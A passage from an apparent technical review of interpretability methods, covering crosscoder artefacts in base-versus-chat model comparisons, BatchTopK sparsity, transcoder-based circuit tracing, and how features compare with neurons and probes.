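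One cause is shrinkage. Suppose a feature has an activity of 1 and should contribute 2 to the chat model and 0.3 to the base model. With λ = 0.8, the best length $d$ for the base model minimises

$$(0.3 - d)^2 + 0.8\,d$$

The minimum is at $d = 0$, so the base model's contribution becomes part of the reconstruction error. The length remains 1.6 for the chat model, and the feature looks new.

The other cause is decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one shared concept with two features. If a shared feature has an activity of 2 and a length of 1 in each model, its penalty is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each with an activity of 2 and a length of 1 in its own model, have a total penalty of 2 × (1 + 0) + 2 × (0 + 1) = 4. The reconstructions are also identical, so the training loss doesn't favor the shared feature.

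To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues took each supposedly chat-only feature and found the multiple of its chat direction that best fits the base model's states:

$$\beta^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \lVert \beta\, f(x)\, d^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x) \rVert_2^2$$

They divided this by the same quantity for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models contain it equally. Fitting the reconstruction and the reconstruction error separately shows whether decoupling or shrinkage is the cause.

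They trained a crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2-2B and its chat version. With an L1 penalty, it found 3,176 chat-only features, most of which failed these tests. They then replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch, about 100 per token. Lengths no longer shrink, and a concept split in two takes up two of the limited places instead of one. The BatchTopK crosscoder found fewer chat-only features, but most were genuine.

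A causal test gave consistent results. The researchers added the chat contributions of selected features to the base model's state, ran the result through the chat model's upper layers, and measured how much closer the predictions came to the chat model's. With BatchTopK, the half of the features that looked most chat-specific by length closed 50% of the gap over nine tokens near the start of an answer, while the other half closed 6%. With the L1 penalty, the features that looked most chat-specific did as well as the rest or worse.

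Many of the genuine features have a clear role in conversation. Some respond to false statements by the user, to questions about the model's own experiences or to particular kinds of request that the model should refuse. About 40% respond mainly to the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. But all the features together closed only 59% of the gap over whole answers, and the reconstruction error accounted for at least as much of the difference. The method also can't distinguish a concept learned in chat training from an old one that now responds to different text.

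Bayazit and colleagues used the L1 penalty five months later, and their causal shares don't protect against its artefacts. If the penalty shrinks a feature's direction to zero in one copy, removing the feature there has no effect, so its share in that copy is also zero. Suspiciously, their annotations of OLMo include two features that both detect regular plural nouns, one specific to the copy at 4 billion tokens and the other to the copy at 33 billion. A change of direction between the copies wouldn't require two features, since each copy has its own decoder. Either the two respond to different plural nouns, or the crosscoder split one shared feature. The broad shift from words to grammatical classes may well be real, but when a particular feature appears or vanishes is less certain.

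### Circuits made of features

In 2025, Hanna and colleagues released circuit-tracer, a software library that links features into circuits. It uses transcoders, which imitate what a feed-forward block does to its input, whereas sparse autoencoders reconstruct a single state (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes an earlier method that built circuits by repeatedly extending the highest-scoring paths.

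*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes how the newer procedure works. For one prompt, it replaces every feed-forward block with its transcoder and adds an error term for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. It also holds the attention weights fixed. The direct effect of feature $s$ on feature $t$ is then linear:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ measures how strongly its output feeds into $t$. The procedure traces at most the 7,500 most influential features and prunes the weak links. It takes seconds for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

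The error terms make the replacement model's output match the original's on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the features are right. The attention weights are fixed, so the graph, like information flow routes, can't show why a head attended to a particular word.

The library is used well beyond grammar. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) calls it the open-source reference implementation and tries to automate grouping features, which people usually do by hand. It also reports that Hanna and Ameisen used feature circuits to study whether models plan rhymes. They required a feature for the planned word to be active before the model writes that word, and to influence the output. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library supported by the Tübingen AI Center, trains transcoders that span several layers.

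### Features, neurons and probes

It is less clear that features are better units than the ones they replace. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, they were no better than neurons for locating a step of a computation. In work from Oslo, changing a few hand-checked features did not switch a translation into English, but patching the whole state did. Yao and colleagues found an agreement circuit in Pythia-1b with 18 neurons and one attention head, nearly as compact as the feature circuits for garden-path sentences. The tasks and models differ, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it weakens the case for assuming that neurons are too tangled to use. Hanna and Mueller compared their features only with random ones, so their interventions don't show whether features are better than other units.

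To compare features with probes, they identified the features in each layer that most affected the structural probe's output, and checked how many of the circuit's features were among them. In layers 3 and 4, where the grammatical features are, the share was 35 to 45%, compared with almost none by chance. So although the probe was trained only on parsed sentences, it drew on many of the features in those layers that affect the model's next word, but fewer than half of them. The probe alone couldn't have shown which of its features the model used.
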